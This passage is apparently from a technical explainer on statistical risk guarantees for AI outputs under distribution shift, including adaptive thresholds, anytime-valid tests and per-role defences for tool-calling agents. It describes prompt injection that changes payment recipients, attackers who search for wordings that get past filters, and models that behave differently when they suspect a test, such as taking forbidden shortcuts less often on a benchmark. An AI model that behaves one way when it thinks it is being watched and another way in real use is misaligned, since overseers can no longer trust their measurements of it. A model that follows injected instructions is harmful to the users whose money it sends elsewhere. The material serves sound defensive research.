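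This method needs a sample of new prompts but no new labels. It assumes the system's reliability on each kind of prompt has not changed, and it cannot correct for kinds of prompt missing from the calibration set. Unequal weights also make the estimate less precise. In the example, the 1,000 weighted cases give only about as much precision as 360 unweighted ones.

### Adjusting the threshold after each answer

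Adaptive conformal inference does not try to model the change. It tightens the threshold after an error and loosens it slightly after any other outcome. For a system that shows answers scoring at least λ, the update is:

new λ = old λ + γ × (loss − α)

The loss is 1 if the system shows a wrong answer and 0 if it shows a correct one or refuses. With α = 10% and a step size γ of 0.01, an error raises the threshold by 0.009 and any other outcome lowers it by 0.001. The threshold therefore stays level only if one request in ten ends in an error.

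Adding up the updates over T requests gives:

average loss = α + (final λ − initial λ)/(γT)

If scores lie between 0 and 1, the threshold cannot rise much above 1, because above 1 the system shows nothing and so makes no errors. After 10,000 requests with γ = 0.01, the average loss exceeds α by at most about one percentage point. This bound holds for any sequence of requests, even one chosen by an attacker.

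However, the average includes refusals, so the error rate among the answers shown can be much higher than α. The guarantee also does little to limit errors over short periods, so a burst of errors can occur before the threshold adjusts. And the system needs prompt feedback on whether each answer was wrong, which is impossible to get for harms that nobody notices.

### Calibrated on one dataset, used on another

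Kotte tested thresholds that were calibrated on one dataset and applied to another, in 16 transfers. Some went from finding names in news articles to finding them in noisier text written by internet users, and others went from trivia questions to questions that people had typed into Google. The target was a 10% error rate among answers shown, but the models' base risk on the new datasets was between 40% and 84%. At those rates, any valid method must refuse at least 33% to 82% of the time.

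Fixed thresholds missed the target on 14 of the 16 transfers. Adaptive updates also missed it on 14 of the 16 at each of seven step sizes. The few runs that met the target refused nearly everything.

The adaptive results are hard to interpret because Kotte's published update rule has the opposite sign from the one above. The system answers when the score is at or above the threshold, but the published rule lowers the threshold after an error, so errors would make the system answer more often. Refusals would raise the threshold and lead to more refusals. If the experiments used this rule, they do not show how well a correct version would work. The same doubt applies to Kotte's more encouraging result on data split by order, where adaptive updates reduced the number of violations across 25 configurations from 15 to 1, because a system that drifts into refusing everything also has no violations.

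Even with the right sign, adaptive updates would not have guaranteed the target in this test, because they limit errors as a share of all requests, while the target was for errors as a share of the answers shown.

Kotte also tried a monitor that abstains whenever it cannot certify the risk among the answers shown. It had no violations on the 16 transfers. On easier data, where the target was achievable, it answered between 65% and 97% of requests.

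This monitor needs full feedback, which means checking whether every answer was right, including those the system withheld. Kotte proves that if feedback covers only the shown answers, a system cannot keep the error rate among them below a target at all times under arbitrary changes, unless it never answers. Withheld answers then give no evidence of whether the system has become reliable on a new kind of request, so testing this requires showing an answer that may be wrong.

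With full feedback, the system can test itself on answers it withholds from users before it shows them any. A change that comes just after the system passes this test will still affect users before the monitor can respond.

### Tests that allow constant checking

An ordinary statistical test is valid for one look at the data, and every further look gives a bad system another chance to pass by luck. The confidence level of an anytime-valid test, such as the betting test that Kotte used, holds across all checks together, so the developer can check after each answer and stop at any time.

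Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Conformal Selective Acting*, use such tests for models that keep learning after deployment. Their main example is a hospital that retrains its question-answering model every week on its own cases and must keep errors below 5% of the answers it releases. Retraining breaks exchangeability because the model that wrote last month's calibration answers is no longer in use.

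The method runs a separate betting test for each of 15 thresholds. When an answer passes a threshold, that test's balance rises if the answer is correct and falls if it is wrong. Answers that do not pass leave the balance unchanged. The system then uses the loosest threshold whose balance is high enough to certify it, or refuses if there is none. Each test requires correctness verdicts on all the answers that would pass its threshold, including answers that the system withholds.

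The guarantee holds at all times simultaneously, but it limits the error rate among released answers to α plus two additions, a margin that shrinks as more answers are released and an allowance for gradual changes in the system. Ignoring constants, the main term of the margin at δ = 5% is about 22 percentage points after 100 released answers and 2.3 after 10,000. The guarantee is therefore weakest in the first weeks, although Khosravi and Huo give the harm of early failures as one reason for the method.

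In practice, the error rate stayed within the limit. It never rose above α in 480 simulated streams of questions from eight datasets, or in 100 runs from five tests in which Khosravi and Huo retrained the model between rounds. In the retraining tests, the system answered at least half of the questions. A harder test arranged the questions in 16 unfavourable ways:

| Method | Arrangements with a violation (of 16) | Arrangements refused entirely (of 16) |
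|---|---|---|
| Khosravi and Huo's method | 0 | 9 |
| Conformal risk control | 4 | 9 |
| Weighted calibration | 12 | 0 |
| Adaptive conformal inference | 15 | 0 |
| Answering everything | 16 | 0 |

Khosravi and Huo say their method was the only one that avoided violations and kept answering in every setting, but it refused every question in 9 of the 16 settings. The test also counts a violation whenever the running error rate exceeds α, which is a stricter standard than weighted or adaptive methods guarantee.

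The guarantee applies to the verdicts of an automatic verifier, such as a rule that checks drug doses. If that rule can run before an answer goes out, the hospital can withhold every answer that fails it. The betting method is useful when the verdict arrives after the answer has gone out. Khosravi and Huo leave imperfect judges, including language models, to future work.

### A low average and a bad group

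The average risk can be 5% even when a tenth of the prompts have a 50% risk, if the rest have none. In general, an average limit of α allows a risk of up to α/p within a group that makes up a share p of the cases.

Rahman and colleagues study this problem in agents that call tools, such as functions for sending an email or making a payment. The arguments of a payment call include the amount and the recipient's account. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker hides text in an email or web page to change these arguments. Untrusted text does little harm if it influences the wording of a message, but a great deal if it changes the account that receives the money. Arguments that set an action's destination made up about 12% of the total, so a 1% limit on violations across all arguments allows a violation rate of about 8% among them.

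A low average violation rate can be badly misleading. In an experiment on InjecAgent, a collection of prompt injection attacks, with a 10% overall limit, only 2.9% of all arguments were violations, but every attacked destination got through.

To fix this, they calibrate a separate threshold for each argument role, such as destination, credential, command or content. If an argument's score suggests too much influence from untrusted text, the system restores a trusted value or blocks the argument. Each model had 145 to 531 destination arguments for calibration, enough to certify a 1% limit.

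Credentials were much rarer, with at most 22 calibration cases per model, so Rahman and colleagues pooled them with destinations and commands. Pooling them brings back the original problem on a smaller scale. If credentials made up 5% of the pool, a 1% limit on the pool would allow a violation rate of up to 20% among credentials.

They tested the method on recorded runs of six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. This table gives averages across the models:

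| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed when suspect arguments are blocked | Tasks completed when trusted values are restored | Harmless arguments changed or blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 35.1% | 35.1% | 0% |
| One threshold for all arguments | 6.0% | 27.4% | 35.0% | 16.4% |
| Fixed per-argument rule | 2.1% | 27.2% | 32.3% | 6.6% |
| Separate threshold for each role | 0.0% | 9.9% | 25.2% | 30.6% |

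Separate thresholds stopped every attack but greatly reduced the number of completed tasks. The comparison with a single threshold is uneven because the single threshold had a looser limit of 10%. In another test, Rahman and colleagues gave several single-threshold methods a 1% limit on destinations. Each exceeded the limit on at least one model, with violation rates of up to 21.2%, while separate thresholds never exceeded 0.3%. That test used a diagnostic score that a real system could not compute, because it requires reading the attacker's text.

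The advantage came mainly from treating the roles separately. When Rahman and colleagues tested the thresholds on new attacks and models without recalibrating, fixed thresholds for each role met a 2% limit as reliably as calibrated ones. Calibration helped more once they had collected labels under the new conditions. It then met the limit in 97.5% of cases, compared with 89.4% for fixed thresholds. All these results come from replayed runs, in which the agent could not respond to a blocked argument by trying something else.

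The protection that a limit on the violation rate gives also depends on how common attacks are, because the measured rate is the share of arguments under attack multiplied by the share of those attacks that succeed. In the tests, between 85% and 94% of destination arguments were under attack. If only 1% were under attack in real use, a 1% limit would allow every attack to succeed. Rahman and colleagues therefore also describe calibration on attacked arguments alone, which limits the success rate of attacks regardless of how common they are.

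### Prompts chosen to make the system fail

An attacker can turn a rare failure into a common one by sending only prompts from the worst group. The attacker can find such prompts by trying different wordings until one gets a harmful answer past the filter, then keep using that wording. The filter's 5% miss rate is still correct for unsafe answers drawn at random, but it doesn't apply to answers the attacker has selected this way.

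Weighted calibration cannot restore the guarantee against an attacker who uses a rare phrase. If the phrase appears in one ordinary request in ten million and in every request from the attacker, its weight is ten million, and the calibration set almost certainly contains no example of it. The total variation distance between ordinary and attacker requests is close to 1, so the bound for changed prompts allows any level of risk.

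Recalibrating on new attacks can restore the guarantee, but it may make the system much less useful. Rahman and colleagues tested attacks in which the attacker's exact words no longer appeared in the text that the agent read, which defeated a detector based on matching text. A fixed threshold, set on older attacks to limit violations to 2%, then allowed 4.8% on average and 60% in the worst case. Recalibrating separate thresholds on the new attacks cut the rate to 0.04%, but the system changed or blocked 84% of harmless arguments because the detector's scores carried so little information.

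The new certificate covers only attacks like those in the new calibration set, so the attacker can change methods again. The ratio bounds from limited redraws, best-of-n and consensus sampling do not have this weakness, but they give little protection if the models they compare with are also unsafe on the attacker's prompt.

### Agents that change their own inputs

An agent's actions affect what it sees next, so its steps are not exchangeable. Suppose reviewers label steps from runs with no earlier mistakes and find errors in 1% of them. In use, a mistake stays in the agent's files and messages, and every later step has a 30% chance of going wrong. The error rate averages 3.6% over 20 steps and reaches 6.0% at the 20th. A threshold calibrated on the reviewers' sample would not account for this increase.

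The filter also changes which steps the agent takes, because the agent may respond to a blocked action by trying another way to reach the same goal. Runs recorded without the filter contain none of these second attempts, so they are a poor basis for calibrating the filter.

One solution is to treat each run as a single case. Runs for different users can be exchangeable even though the steps within each run are not, if the agent and filter are the same in calibration and in use. The loss could be 1 if any step causes harm and 0 otherwise. Limiting the probability of a harmful run to 1% then requires at least 99 labelled runs, which involves labelling many more steps.

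Rahman and colleagues recommend a similar correction for tool calls. In their main results, they count every argument separately, but arguments from the same run may be correlated, so 1,000 arguments from 100 runs can contain much less information than 1,000 independent ones. Keeping one argument per role from each run, or using the worst one, avoids overstating the sample size.

A developer may also want to stop a failing run before it ends. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka et al., 2025) turns a verifier's scores for successive steps into a sequential test. A simple version keeps a running total that starts at 1. After each step, it multiplies the total by how many times likelier the latest score is in failing runs than in successful ones, given the earlier scores. If three scores in a row are each three times as likely in failing runs, the total reaches 27. If the developer stops every run whose total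 reaches 20, a successful run has at most a 5% chance of being interrupted.

This guarantee limits false alarms, but it doesn't limit harm. A verifier whose scores are unrelated to failure would keep the total at 1 and never stop a failing run. For a safety guarantee, the developer could reverse the test and let the agent take an irreversible action only after the evidence of success reaches 20. At most 5% of failing runs would then reach that threshold. Both versions need labelled runs to estimate the ratios, and can fail if the agent or its tasks change.

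### Models that suspect a test

Calibration data often come from tests, and a model may behave differently when it suspects it is being tested. In 96% of runs in a pre-release test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. The figure comes from 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

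This finding puts exchangeability in doubt, here the assumption that test inputs and real inputs come from the same distribution. A model calculates its output probabilities from its input, so they are the same for a test and a real request with identical tokens. Any difference in behaviour has to come from cues in the input, such as an unrealistic file name or an overly convenient temptation. The guarantee can fail even with perfect labels and independent test cases, because real requests lack those cues.

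Suppose a model acts unsafely in 1% of runs when it suspects a test and in 5% when it does not. If it suspects a test in 96% of calibration runs, the measured rate is 1.2%. If it suspects one in only 10% of real runs, the true rate is 4.6%. More calibration runs would make the 1.2% estimate more precise but no closer to the true rate. If the developer could detect the model's suspicion, weighting the calibration runs to match real use could help in principle. But 1,000 weighted runs would give only as much information as about 49 unweighted ones, because the model would not suspect a test in only 40 of them.

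The 96% figure does not show that the model behaves differently in tests and in use, which is what matters for calibration. A model can consider that it might be in a test without concluding that it is, and if it does so equally often in real use, it may behave the same way in both settings.

Evidence about that difference is mixed. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations from real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but stating a purpose for the test changed its results substantially, in a direction that depended on whether the stated purpose was correct.

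*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an informal experiment that found a change in the more worrying direction. Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs on a task designed to tempt it, but in only 7% when told that the task was part of a benchmark. For the previous version, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment used one task, and peralice calls the work very tentative.

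Anthropic has looked for signs of test awareness inside its models. It found that this awareness shaped a concrete choice in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). cheema argues that Anthropic has said little about how much those choices changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. A developer needs to know both to correct a calibrated limit.

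The most direct fix is to calibrate on real requests, with the same system prompt, tools and conversation history as in use. Before release, developers can approximate this by replaying recent conversations, as OpenAI does. OpenAI also monitors its models during training and after deployment, as described in *How we measure alignment* (2026). Replays still differ somewhat from real use, particularly for agents, because a simulated tool may not respond like the real one. After release, developers can have people label a random sample of live outputs. This avoids the artificial cues of a test, but the first users receive answers before the developer has enough labels to certify the system.
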